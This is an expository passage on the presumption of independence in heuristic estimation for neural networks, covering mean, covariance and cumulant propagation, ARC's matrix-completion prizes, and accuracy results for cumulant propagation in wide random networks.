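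Noise that averages to zero before a non-linear step usually does not average to zero afterwards. If the input to a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the output averages s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. This average depends on the shape of the distribution. Noise that is always s or −s, with equal probability, gives an average output of 0.5s. Noise that is zero on 99 per cent of inputs, and otherwise equally likely to be 10s or −10s, has the same mean and standard deviation but gives only 0.05s. The effect also depends on what the noise is added to. If the input would be 2s without the noise, Gaussian noise rarely takes it below zero, and raises the average output by less than 0.01s.

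This bias can be much larger than the random fluctuations. Suppose 10,000 units each receive independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the next layer adds up their ReLU outputs. The sum averages about 40, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. An analyst can't presume that the noise averages to zero both before and after the ReLU, because both are true only if there is no noise. The analyst can calculate the bias and apply the presumption to what remains, but that requires an assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

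Analysts often assume a Gaussian shape. In Winer's list, treating every distribution as Gaussian is a separate heuristic from presuming independence, but the two are connected. The input to a unit is a weighted sum of many earlier outputs, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is close to Gaussian if the outputs are independent and none dominates. Zero correlation does not guarantee this. The total that is usually 0 but occasionally 100 or −100 is a sum of uncorrelated terms, and its distribution is far from Gaussian.

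Variables can also each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian, since joint Gaussianity requires every weighted sum of them to be Gaussian. For example, reversing the sign of a mean-zero Gaussian variable Z with probability 1/2, independently of Z, gives another Gaussian variable that is uncorrelated with Z. But their sum is exactly zero half the time, so it is not Gaussian. Zero covariance between Gaussian variables implies independence only when they are jointly Gaussian.

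### Independence given a known cause

In his 2012 blog post, Tao calls the presumption of independence the basic heuristic and adds an advanced one. Christiano and colleagues adopt both without revision. The advanced heuristic applies when there is an obvious correlation but no reason to suspect any others. It treats the events as conditionally independent, given whatever causes the correlation. For two events A and B with a common cause C, this means

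P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

where the bar means "given".

Vaintrob gives a simple example in a later post, *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*. A random whole number is divisible by 4 with probability 1/4 and by 6 with probability 1/6. Presuming independence gives a 1/24 chance that it is divisible by both, but the true figure is 1/12. The estimate is too low because both events require an even number. Among even numbers the two events are independent, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, so both occur with probability 1/6. Half of all numbers are even, which makes the overall probability 1/12. Presuming independence only among odd numbers likewise doubles the twin prime estimate.

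Error terms can also have a common cause. Suppose the 10,000 terms have pairwise correlations of 0.01 because 1 per cent of each term's variance follows the length of the input text. For texts of a given length, the terms are independent and their total has a standard deviation of about 1. But the mean of that total shifts by 10 when the length is one standard deviation above or below its mean. Someone who knows about the effect of length can calculate both the shift and the remaining spread. Someone who doesn't, and so presumes the terms are independent, will estimate the total's standard deviation as 1 when it is about 10 across texts of all lengths.

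Conditioning on more information can make independent variables dependent. The coin flips A and B are independent, but given that their product is 1, either flip determines the other. Tao's rule is therefore to condition on the cause of the correlation, not on everything the analyst knows.

Physicists have long used a similar method, the mean-field approximation. It treats many interacting parts as independent, giving each part its own distribution and having it respond only to the average effect of the others. Christiano and colleagues give an example that amounts to a mean-field approximation. Fifteen balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Calculating the joint distribution of all the balls after 20 seconds is hopeless, but it is easy to follow each ball's own distribution and treat the balls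 as independent. Each ball soon has an almost exactly even chance of being on either half, so the probability that most are on the left is about 50 per cent.

The mean-field approximation applies Tao's basic heuristic to every part of a system, and it fails when the parts share a cause. For example, the atoms of a magnet tend to point the same way, even if up and down are equally likely overall. If we gave each atom an independent 50 per cent chance of pointing up, we would wrongly predict that the atoms nearly cancel out. With the advanced heuristic, we instead treat the atoms as independent given the magnet's overall direction, then average over the two directions.

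A still more general approach is to treat components as being as independent as the observations allow. A standard way to make this precise is maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that matches the observations. This gives full independence if we observe only each component's separate distribution, and a joint Gaussian if we observe only the means and covariances.

Choosing the observations is then the difficult part. In his comment, Vaintrob asked which independence assumption would describe how an image network handles the random texture of a cat's fur, and said nobody had yet proposed one. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* he withdrew much of his earlier scepticism about ARC's programme. He still held that no presumption of independence is preferred, and that each use of one is a mathematical statement that somebody has to prove for the case at hand, but he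 accepted that some presumptions are true more often than others.

### What is random when the weights are fixed

All of these definitions refer to averages and probabilities, so they depend on what is varying. Consider two units that read the same 256 numbers x₁, …, x₂₅₆, with weights aᵢ and bᵢ. The first computes Σ aᵢxᵢ and the second Σ bᵢxᵢ. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of the two units is

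Σ aᵢbᵢ,

which is a fixed number once the weights are fixed. An average of this kind, over random inputs to a particular network, is what statistical physicists call a quenched average.

An average over random choices of the weights is called an annealed average. If each weight is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1/256, then Σ aᵢbᵢ averages zero over all draws, but in any one network it is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, above or below zero. These units are therefore uncorrelated on average over random networks, but correlated in nearly every individual network. Training can make the correlation much larger. If it gives both units the same weights, they will always agree, and the annealed average of zero will be irrelevant.

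Wu and colleagues' algorithms estimate a quenched average, the expected output of a given network over random inputs, but their main theorem bounds the squared error only on average over random weights. If that average is ε², one network in a hundred could still have an error of 10ε. The theorem also does not apply to trained networks, because their weights are not independent random draws.

Quenched averages hold only for the input distribution used to calculate them. An error that is large on one random input in 10,000 may be acceptable in ordinary use, but someone who deliberately looks for such inputs could trigger it every time.

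A third kind of probability describes an observer's uncertainty about a fixed number. If positive and negative values of Σ aᵢbᵢ seem equally likely before anyone calculates it, zero is a reasonable guess, even if the weights were not drawn at random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a heuristic estimator as a procedure that extracts this kind of subjective expectation from a state of knowledge. Winer's post for ARC compares such probabilities to the bets of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who would put a 50 per cent chance on the trillionth digit of π being even. The presumption of independence is a guess in this sense, so presuming that an uncalculated covariance is zero provides no evidence that it is small.

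Heuristic estimators often combine this uncertainty with the randomness of the inputs. When Christiano and colleagues estimate how often a circuit outputs 1, they often treat each input as an unknown bit instead of considering a sum over all possible inputs. They call the two views essentially equivalent because averages add up the same way in both. The equivalence holds for an average, but not for how failures are distributed.

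Suppose an estimator puts the probability of a forbidden output at 0.001. This could mean that one input in a thousand produces it, so a million random inputs will almost certainly produce about a thousand failures. It could also mean that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an undiscovered mechanism makes the network fail on every input, and that otherwise it never fails. The expected number of failures is a thousand in both cases. But in the second case there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a million failures, which someone who treated failures on different inputs as independent would consider practically impossible. Every input passes through the same weights, so one overlooked relation between the weights can affect all the inputs at once.

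## How mean, covariance and cumulant propagation apply the default

Nobody can examine every pair of quantities in a large computation, so an estimator needs a fixed rule for what to calculate and what to set to zero. Christiano and colleagues describe a series of such rules. Each works through the computation in order and estimates a few statistics of every intermediate value from those of earlier values. The rules track different statistics and treat the rest as zero.

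### A circuit of logic gates

The simplest rule tracks one number per value. Take a circuit of logic gates whose inputs are random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the two inputs of a gate equal 1 with estimated probabilities p and q, the estimated probability that its output equals 1 is

- AND: pq
- OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)
- XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

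These formulas are correct if a gate's two inputs are independent, so the rule sets their covariance to zero at every gate.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a three-input circuit that ends in an XOR of two AND gates. One circuit that fits their description is

A = (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

B = (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

output = A XOR B.

Each OR gate gets an estimate of 3/4 and the XOR of z₁ and z₃ gets 1/2, so A and B each get 3/8. The estimate for the output is then (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64. But only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), produce a 1, so the true probability is 2/8, or 16/64.

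The whole error comes from treating the covariance between A and B as zero. A and B do each equal 1 on 3/8 of inputs, and the inputs of every gate before the last one are uncorrelated. But A and B both depend on z₁ XOR z₃, so they equal 1 together on 2/8 of inputs, while independence would give 9/64. Their covariance is therefore 7/64. An XOR gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, so the overlap is subtracted from both A's share and B's. Ignoring the covariance therefore adds 2 × 7/64 = 14/64 to the estimate.

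### Mean propagation

Neural networks work with real numbers, so Christiano and colleagues turn to arithmetic circuits, which consist of constants, sums and products. The inputs z₁, z₂ and so on are independent standard normal variables. Mean propagation keeps an estimate of each value's mean and uses two rules:

E[x + y] = E[x] + E[y]

E[xy] ≈ E[x]E[y]

The rule for sums is exact. The rule for products sets Cov(x, y) to zero.

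Mean propagation gives the wrong answer even for z², which a circuit computes as z times z. When z has mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation gives 0 × 0 = 0, because multiplying the means in effect treats z as independent of itself. The true mean of z² is the variance of z, which is 1.

The same problem is less obvious in (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where mean propagation gives 0 × 1 = 0. The product expands to z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂², which has a mean of 1 because z₂² has a mean of 1. The two factors are related because z₂ appears in both. Christiano and colleagues expect mean propagation to typically do better than always guessing zero, but they do not know how to state this formally enough to prove it.

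### Covariance propagation

Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each value and its covariance with every other value. The rules for sums remain exact, since Cov(x + y, w) = Cov(x, w) + Cov(y, w). For a product p = xy and any other value w, the rules are

E[p] = E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y)

Cov(p, w) ≈ Cov(x, w)E[y] + Cov(y, w)E[x]

Var(p) ≈ Cov(x, y)² + 2Cov(x, y)E[x]E[y] + Var(x)Var(y) + Var(x)E[y]² + Var(y)E[x]².

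The first of these is exact if its input statistics are exact. The second depends on how x, y and w vary together, which their pairwise covariances do not determine. Christiano and colleagues treat the three as jointly Gaussian, which sets the third cumulant κ(x, y, w) to zero. They justify this mainly by maximum entropy. The rule for the variance of a product also sets third and fourth cumulants to zero.

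For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the method starts from the variance of z₂ and works forwards:

Cov(z₂, z₂) = 1, so Cov(1 + z₂, z₂) = 1, so Cov(1 + z₂, z₁ + z₂) = 1.

The estimated mean of the product is then 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

Errors appear when a circuit multiplies values that are already products, because a product of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. The table shows the rules applied to powers of a single standard normal input z.

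| Function and how the circuit computes it | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| z², as z × z | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z⁴, as z² × z² | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| z⁴, as z³ × z, with z³ = z² × z | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| z⁸, as z⁴ × z⁴, with z⁴ = z² × z² | 0 | 25 | 105 |

The two circuits for z⁴ compute the same function, but covariance propagation estimates its mean as 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The first circuit requires only the variance of z², which the Gaussian rule gets right because z is Gaussian. The second requires Cov(z³, z), and the rule for the covariance of a product omits κ(z², z, z), which equals 2. So the terms the default omits depend on the steps of a computation as well as its result. That suits an estimator meant to be based on a network's mechanism, but it also means that rewriting a network without changing its behaviour can change the estimate.

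Christiano and colleagues tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and found that it often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation. They add that one can easily construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than making no estimate at all.

### Joint cumulants

Tracking relations among three or more values requires a general definition of the cumulants that have so far appeared one at a time. The definition uses partitions, which are ways of dividing a set into groups. For variables X₁, …, Xₙ, the joint cumulants κ are the numbers that satisfy

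E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] is the sum, over all partitions of {1, …, n}, of the product of κ(Xᵢ : i in S) over the groups S in the partition.

One variable has one partition, so κ(X) = E[X]. Two variables have two partitions, one that keeps them together and one that separates them, so E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y), and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Three variables have five partitions and four have fifteen. At each stage, the smaller groups already determine every cumulant but one, and the equation defines the new one as whatever remains. Christiano and colleagues describe this new cumulant as the intrinsically nth-order part of the average.

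A joint cumulant is zero if some of its variables are independent of all the others. The converse also holds for two bounded variables X and Y, which are independent if every cumulant containing both of them and nothing else is zero, including those with repeats such as κ(X, X, Y). Zero covariance is only the first of these conditions. In the earlier example, Z and Z² − 1 have zero covariance, but κ(Z, Z, Z² − 1) = 2.

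The default of setting an unknown third cumulant to zero extends to groups of any size. If nobody knows of a relation among n variables beyond those within smaller groups, the estimator sets their joint cumulant to zero. For n = 2, this is the presumption of independence itself. For four variables A, B, C and D that each average zero, the definition gives

E[ABCD] = Cov(A, B)Cov(C, D) + Cov(A, C)Cov(B, D) + Cov(A, D)Cov(B, C) + κ(A, B, C, D).

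Suppose Cov(A, B) and Cov(C, D) are 1 and the other covariances are 0. Setting the unknown κ to zero gives an estimate of 1 for E[ABCD]. Multiplying the four means would give 0. Christiano and colleagues reject that estimate because it ignores two known correlations that affect the answer.

Cumulant propagation applies this default at every gate. Sums are again exact, because a cumulant of x + y with any other variables is the sum of the corresponding cumulants of x and of y. For a product, where R stands for the other variables in the cumulant, the rule is

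κ(xy, R) = κ(x, y, R) + Σ κ(x, T)κ(y, U), over all ways of splitting R into T and U.

This formula is also exact, but its first term contains one more variable than the cumulant on the left. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to order K therefore needs cumulants of order K + 1 at product gates, and it sets those to zero. With K = 3, the estimator calculates κ(z², z, z) = 2 in the second circuit for z⁴, adds it to the 1 it had before, and gets the true mean of 3.

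The computation required grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 variances and covariances, but about 167 million third cumulants. Christiano and colleagues say that higher cumulants kept improving their estimates but took more computation, though they published no measurements.

### Letting an argument choose the correlations

Most of those cumulants may be too small to matter, so an estimator could use less computation by tracking only the important ones. In sparse covariance propagation, a heuristic argument is a list of pairs of values. The estimator calculates the covariances of the listed pairs and sets all others to zero. If it receives several arguments, it combines their lists. Its running time is roughly proportional to the size of the circuit plus the number of listed pairs. When the lists contain every pair, it gives the same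 answer as full covariance propagation.

For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), a sufficient argument lists the three pairs in the chain above. If any of them is missing, the estimate goes back to 0. For example, listing only the two factors does not help, because the estimator calculates their covariance from that of 1 + z₂ and z₂, which it treats as zero unless that pair is also listed. Like the steps of a proof, each pair relies on the one before. The list contains no numbers, so someone who submits an argument can choose which pairs the estimator considers but can't set their covariances.

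A correct argument can make an estimate worse. The mean of z₁² − z₂² is 0. With no arguments, the estimator gives the right answer because it wrongly estimates the mean of each square as 0 and the errors cancel. An argument that lists only z₁ paired with itself raises the estimate to 1, and adding the corresponding entry for z₂ brings it back to 0. Christiano and colleagues accept this as unavoidable for any estimator that revises its estimate one consideration at a time.

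The same approach works for higher cumulants, with lists of triples or larger groups instead of pairs. Leaving out most covariances reduces the amount of computation from quadratic to roughly linear, but leaving out most cumulants of very high order can reduce it from exponential to polynomial.

### Zeros that contradict the known correlations

Cumulant propagation has almost all the properties that Christiano and colleagues want from a heuristic estimator. The exception is respect for proofs, which requires the estimate of a quantity to be at least zero when someone supplies a proof that the quantity is at least zero. Cumulant propagation can give a negative estimate for the mean of a square, even though a one-line proof shows that the square of a real number is never negative.

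Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and an argument has led the estimator to calculate Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9. Nobody has listed the pair X and Z. Multiplying out a square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

With the default value of zero for Cov(X, Z), the estimate is −1.2.

No three variables could have these covariances. X and Z are both so closely tied to Y that they must also be tied to each other, with Cov(X, Z) between 0.62 and 1. The estimator has not analyzed X and Z together, but the covariances it has calculated for other pairs already rule out zero. A default applied to one pair at a time can't account for this, so a set of individually reasonable guesses can be jointly impossible.

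In this example there is a better guess. Treating X and Z as independent given Y, in line with Tao's advanced heuristic, leads to

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y)Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Y) = 0.81,

and the estimate for the square becomes 0.42. Maximum entropy selects the same value, and Christiano and colleagues think it is probably the right one.

The contradiction gets worse in longer chains. Suppose y₁, …, yₘ each have variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.9, and we track no other covariances. The estimated variance of the alternating sum y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − … is m − 1.8(m − 1), which is −2.2 for five variables and about −798 for a thousand. If we instead assume that the covariance is multiplied by 0.9 with each step along the chain, the estimates are about 1.06 and 53.

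The same zero covariance can also produce errors that are harder to notice than a negative variance. For the original three variables, the default gives E[(X − Z)²] = 2, which passes a check for negative squares even though the two known covariances imply that the true value is at most 0.76.

Christiano and colleagues object to replacing negative estimates of a square with zero, because this discards the calculation behind the estimate and in effect assumes that the unexamined terms exactly cancel the examined ones. It also breaks linearity, the requirement that the estimate of a sum equal the sum of the estimates. In the example, the estimate for the square would be 0, while the estimates for the terms of its expansion would still add up to −1.2.

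Tracking every covariance would prevent this kind of contradiction among covariances, at a cost that grows with the square of the number of values. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no remedy that avoids an exponential cost. One of their examples has a single variable X with mean 0, variance 1, fourth cumulant 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. If the estimator sets the sixth cumulant to zero, then E[X⁴] = 103 and E[X⁶] = 1,515, so

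E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(Christiano and colleagues print −8,485 because they use 100 for E[X⁴], but the sign is the same.) The sixth cumulant would have to be at least 9,094 for these numbers to be possible. Maximum entropy does not help here, because no distribution attains the maximum. A distribution that is nearly always Gaussian but occasionally takes a huge value can match the known cumulants. As the huge value becomes rarer and larger, the entropy approaches its upper limit and the sixth cumulant grows without bound.

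ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 in 2023 for a solution to either of two questions about the simplest form of the problem, in which most entries of a table of covariances are missing. The first is how to tell quickly whether the missing entries can be filled in so that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance. The second is how to find such entries quickly when the known ones come from a real covariance table. "Quickly" means in time roughly proportional to the number of variables times the number of known entries, and only logarithmically dependent on the precision required.

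Nobody fully solved either problem during the contest. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* records three partial prizes of $500 and concludes that the problems are hard and probably have no simple solution that ARC overlooked. In January 2024, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented methods for both, based on semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimisation. Their running time depends polynomially on the precision, so each extra decimal place multiplies the work. With the logarithmic dependence ARC wanted, each extra place would add only a little work.

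Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, proved that if P ≠ PP, no fast estimator can have all the other desired properties and also give a non-negative estimate whenever an argument proves that a function is non-negative on every input. P ≠ PP roughly means that no general fast method can decide whether a program outputs 1 on more than half of its possible inputs. Almost all computer scientists believe this.

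ARC responded by weakening the requirement. The estimated variance of a weighted sum must be non-negative only after someone has supplied the proof for that sum. Until then, the estimator may use a table of covariances that no real variables could have, and it changes the table each time someone points out a sum for which the table gives a negative variance. This fits the idea of a defeasible estimate, but it no longer guarantees that all the estimates at any one moment could be true together. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues had written that they would question some of their optimism about heuristic estimates if no fast method could do better than answering zero in such cases.

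### One layer of a neural network

The linear step of a network layer, which applies the weights, needs no new assumption. If the inputs have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and W is the weight matrix, then the outputs have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Third cumulants transform in the same way with three copies of W, fourth cumulants with four, and so on. Each output cumulant depends only on input cumulants of the same order, so the linear step passes on existing errors but adds no new ones.

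The activation step, which applies the non-linear function, is harder because ReLU is not a combination of sums and products. Wu and colleagues approximate it by one, using a Hermite expansion. The Hermite polynomials begin with 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. If t is a standard normal variable, the product of any two different ones averages to zero, so one can calculate how much of each a function contains without considering the others. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion of ReLU begins

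ReLU(z) ≈ 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1).

This quadratic has the smallest mean squared error of any quadratic for such an input, and it accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance of ReLU's output. For inputs with other means and variances, Wu and colleagues recentre and rescale the polynomials, so each unit gets its own expansion.

The expansion shows how correlations pass through the activation step. If two inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

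0.25ρ + 0.08ρ² + smaller terms.

At the typical correlation of about 0.06 between different units in a random network of width 256, the first term is 0.015 and the second is 0.0003, so Wu and colleagues keep just the first. But a unit's correlation with itself is 1, and there the first term gives a variance of 0.25 when the true value is 0.34. Making the network wider reduces the correlations between different units but not this error. They therefore calculate variances separately, by averaging the square of the activation function over the Gaussian distribution. For higher orders, they likewise expand powers of the activation function to accurately calculate cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once.

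The simplest version of their algorithm, which they also call mean propagation, goes slightly further than the 2022 method of that name. It tracks each unit's mean and each layer's average variance, and sets every covariance between different units to zero. The next version tracks all the covariances and sets third and higher cumulants to zero, so it treats the inputs of each activation step as jointly Gaussian. Wu and colleagues note that formulas for carrying means and variances through a ReLU go back at least to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999. Their own contributions include extending the method to cumulants of any order. The general formula sums over the ways of linking the units' Hermite terms through the cumulants of their inputs, leaving out any arrangement that splits into separate pieces.

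Both versions get the average output wrong for a very small network whose input is a single standard normal variable z. The first layer has two units, a = ReLU(z) and b = ReLU(−z), and the second computes ReLU(a − b). Since a − b always equals z, the true average output is 0.40. Both versions correctly find that a and b each have a variance of 0.34 and that a − b averages zero. The simplest version leaves out the covariance of a and b, so it puts the variance of a − b at 0.68 and the average output at 0.33. The covariance version keeps only the first term of the series, which for ρ = −1 gives a covariance of −0.25 instead of the true −0.16, so it puts the variance of a − b at 1.18 and the average output at 0.43. Using the exact covariance would give the right answer. Wu and colleagues expect exact covariances to make little difference in wide random networks, where different units are only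 weakly correlated, but training can produce pairs like a and b.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes the procedure as alternating between two steps, though in practice the algorithm does both at once. A deduction step works out the next layer's cumulants exactly from those of the current layer, and a projection step then drops the terms that matter too little to justify the computation they need. In a wide network with random weights, the weight distribution determines how large each kind of term typically is, so Wu and colleagues can drop terms that they have reason to think are small. A zero therefore means something different here than in sparse covariance propagation, where it stands for a correlation that nobody has pointed out.

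There is no such guide to size for a trained network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), a companion to the paper by Wu and colleagues, says that particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important after training. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are the plain layered networks described here.) ARC suspects that the algorithm would then need "advice" about which departures to track, similar to the lists of pairs and larger groups in the 2022 arguments. The advice would change slightly with each training step, and ARC expects that finding a way to update it will be much harder than handling random weights.

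## How accurate the default is for networks with random weights

The presumption of independence is most likely to hold in networks with random weights, because training hasn't arranged the weights to make units agree or cancel. Random weights also make it possible to prove how large the neglected terms are. Wu and colleagues did this for cumulant propagation in wide networks, then compared the method's accuracy with that of sampling on networks with up to 256 units per layer.

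### Two theorems about wide networks

The networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n units each, and n outputs. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps values at roughly the same scale from layer to layer. The estimator uses the weights of one such network to estimate the average of each output over independent standard normal inputs. The theorems bound the squared error of these estimates, averaged over the random weights.

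The benchmark is sampling. Each run multiplies n numbers by an n × n table at each layer, which takes about n² operations if the depth is fixed. A mean squared error of ε² requires 1/ε² runs, so the total is n²/ε². According to the first theorem, cumulant propagation reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. According to the second theorem, a "factorised" version takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling, as long as ε² is at most of order 1/n². At width 256, ignoring constants, this condition means a typical error below about 0.004, which sampling would need about 65,000 runs to reach.

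Both theorems describe what happens as n grows at a fixed depth. The constant factors they leave out depend on the depth, so the second theorem guarantees that cumulant propagation wins at some width but doesn't specify that width. The theorems also require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n and that the activation functions be polynomials, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to general activation functions with more work.

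The proofs depend on how large each kind of cumulant is in a random network. As the network gets wider, the inputs to its units get closer to Gaussian, so their higher cumulants shrink. The table gives typical cumulant sizes for the inputs to a layer's units, up to constant factors.

| Cumulant | Typical size | At width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one unit | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two different units | 1/√n | 0.06 |
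| Third cumulant | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth cumulant with its units in pairs, such as κ(X, X, Y, Y) | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Any other fourth cumulant | 1/n^1.5 | 0.0002 |

Suppose the estimator tracks all cumulants up to order K and, if K is odd, also accounts for the paired ones of order K + 1. The largest cumulants it omits have a typical size of 1/n^(K/2), so the mean squared error is of order 1/n^K. The estimate takes on the order of n^(K+1) operations, because there are about n^K cumulants of order K and applying the weights multiplies the work by n. For instance, covariance propagation (K = 2) takes about as much computation as n runs of the network and, up to constant factors, is as accurate as n² runs.

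That advantage of a factor of n can disappear because K has to be a whole number. If the target is slightly below 1/n^K, the estimator has to go up to order K + 1, which takes n times as much computation, so the first theorem guarantees only a tie. The factorised version stores the cumulants of order K using about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K. For K of 3 or more, this saves a factor of n without changing the estimate.

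Neglecting many small terms could still cause a large error if they all had the same sign. Suppose the estimates for the n units of one layer are each wrong by about s. A unit in the next layer multiplies these errors by weights of typical size √(2/n) and adds them up. If the signs of the weights matched the signs of the errors, the sum would be roughly s√n, or about 18s at width 256. With random signs it is about 1.4s. For the trained networks of Gross and colleagues, a proof had to allow for something like matching signs. In a network with random weights, each layer's weights are independent of everything in the earlier layers, including the estimator's errors, so Wu and colleagues can prove, rather than presume, that the errors largely cancel on average.

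### Measurements at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. To obtain reference values, Wu and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They used five random seeds for each configuration, averaged the squared error over all outputs, and divided it by the variance of a single run. On this scale, sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N, so the reference values have an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and reducing sampling's error a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many operations.

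At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results for the activation functions GELU and tanh were similar to those for ReLU.

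Wu and colleagues also checked the predicted effect of width. For wide networks with four hidden layers, the error closely followed 1/n^K, so doubling the width halved the error for K = 1 and divided it by eight for K = 3. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The count assumes that the code uses the symmetry of cumulants to avoid repeated work. The actual code doesn't, so it calculates both κ(X, Y, Z) and κ(Z, Y, X) even though they are equal. In running time on a GPU, the algorithms still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but ARC acknowledges that they often lose to it and says it made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware. Wu and colleagues found that a small share of the operations, which ran in slow Python code, took most of the time, and they expect a better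 implementation to fix this. The small number of seeds matters less for gains of this size, but five networks are too few to tell whether one network in a hundred has a much larger error than average.

### What happens when the algorithm drops terms uniformly

The algorithm has two features that treat cumulants with repeated units differently from the rest. Wu and colleagues tested how much these features matter by removing them and measuring the error again.

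The reason for the features lies in the series for the covariance of two units' outputs, which for ReLU began 0.25ρ + 0.08ρ². For any activation function and jointly Gaussian inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ, the series is

Σ (1/k!) × aₖ × bₖ × Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where aₖ and bₖ depend on the activation function and on each unit's own mean and variance. For two different units, successive terms are of order 1/√n, 1/n, 1/n^1.5 and so on. For a unit's own variance, none of the terms shrink with width, so cutting the series off anywhere, and not only after the first term, leaves an error that is the same at every width.

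In a wide ReLU network with these weights, the inputs to the first hidden layer's units have a variance of 2 and the outputs have a variance of 0.68, but the first term of the series gives 0.5. The next set of weights doubles both figures, so the inputs to the second hidden layer have a variance of 1.36 but an estimated variance of 1. For a second-layer unit whose input averages zero, the average output is 0.47 and the estimate is 0.40. These figures are the same for a thousand units per layer as for a million. The following layer's weights have random signs, which, as in the earlier calculation, stop such errors from growing but do not remove them.

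Power cumulants solve this problem. They are joint cumulants of powers of different units, such as κ(X², Y), and they can replace any cumulant in which a unit appears more than once. For example,

Var(X) = E[X²] − E[X]²

κ(X, X, Y) = κ(X², Y) − 2E[X]κ(X, Y).

This is why the algorithm expands powers of the activation function. The first coefficient of such an expansion is an average over a single Gaussian variable, and it includes the entire series that would otherwise be cut off. The algorithm then drops only terms that involve relations between different units, and those do shrink as the network gets wider.

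The other feature deals with the paired fourth cumulants in the table, which are as large as the third cumulants. An estimator that tracked everything up to order 3 and dropped everything of order 4 would be dropping terms as large as some of those it kept. At width 256 there are about 33,000 of these paired cumulants, but the algorithm tracks only one number, their sum over all pairs of units, which is called the full trace. One number is enough because random weights mix all the units in nearly the same proportions. The simplest case is K = 1, where the paired cumulants are the variances. If the units of a layer are uncorrelated, the variance of an input to the next layer is

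Σ wⱼ² Var(Xⱼ).

Each squared weight averages 2/n, so every unit in the next layer receives about twice the previous layer's average variance. In a wide network, the differences between units are small.

With the two features, the error fell as 1/n^K, but without them it no longer fell as the networks got wider, and at width 256 the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling. For K = 1, the reduced algorithm tracks only means, as mean propagation did in 2022, and uses a variance of 1 throughout.

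Both versions apply the default, since each sets to zero whatever it does not track, but only one first uses the distribution of the weights to calculate which terms are small. A cumulant's order alone is a poor guide to its size, since a variance is much larger than a covariance although both are of order 2. Christiano and colleagues had described cumulant propagation in 2022 without these refinements. ARC says that the refinements are essential for a low error and that it found them only because it had made outperforming sampling the aim of its research. The experiments therefore support setting terms to zero after calculating that they are small. They also show that skipping this calculation can make the method fail even in a random network, which has no hidden structure.

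### Deeper networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where the constant depends only on K. Their measurements at width 256 roughly agree, with the error growing like Lᴷ in the deeper networks. At that rate, going from two hidden layers to eight multiplies the error by 64 for K = 3 and by 256 for K = 4. The number of operations in the factorised version also grows with the square of the depth. For sampling, the error on the same scale does not depend on depth, and the number of operations grows only in proportion to depth.

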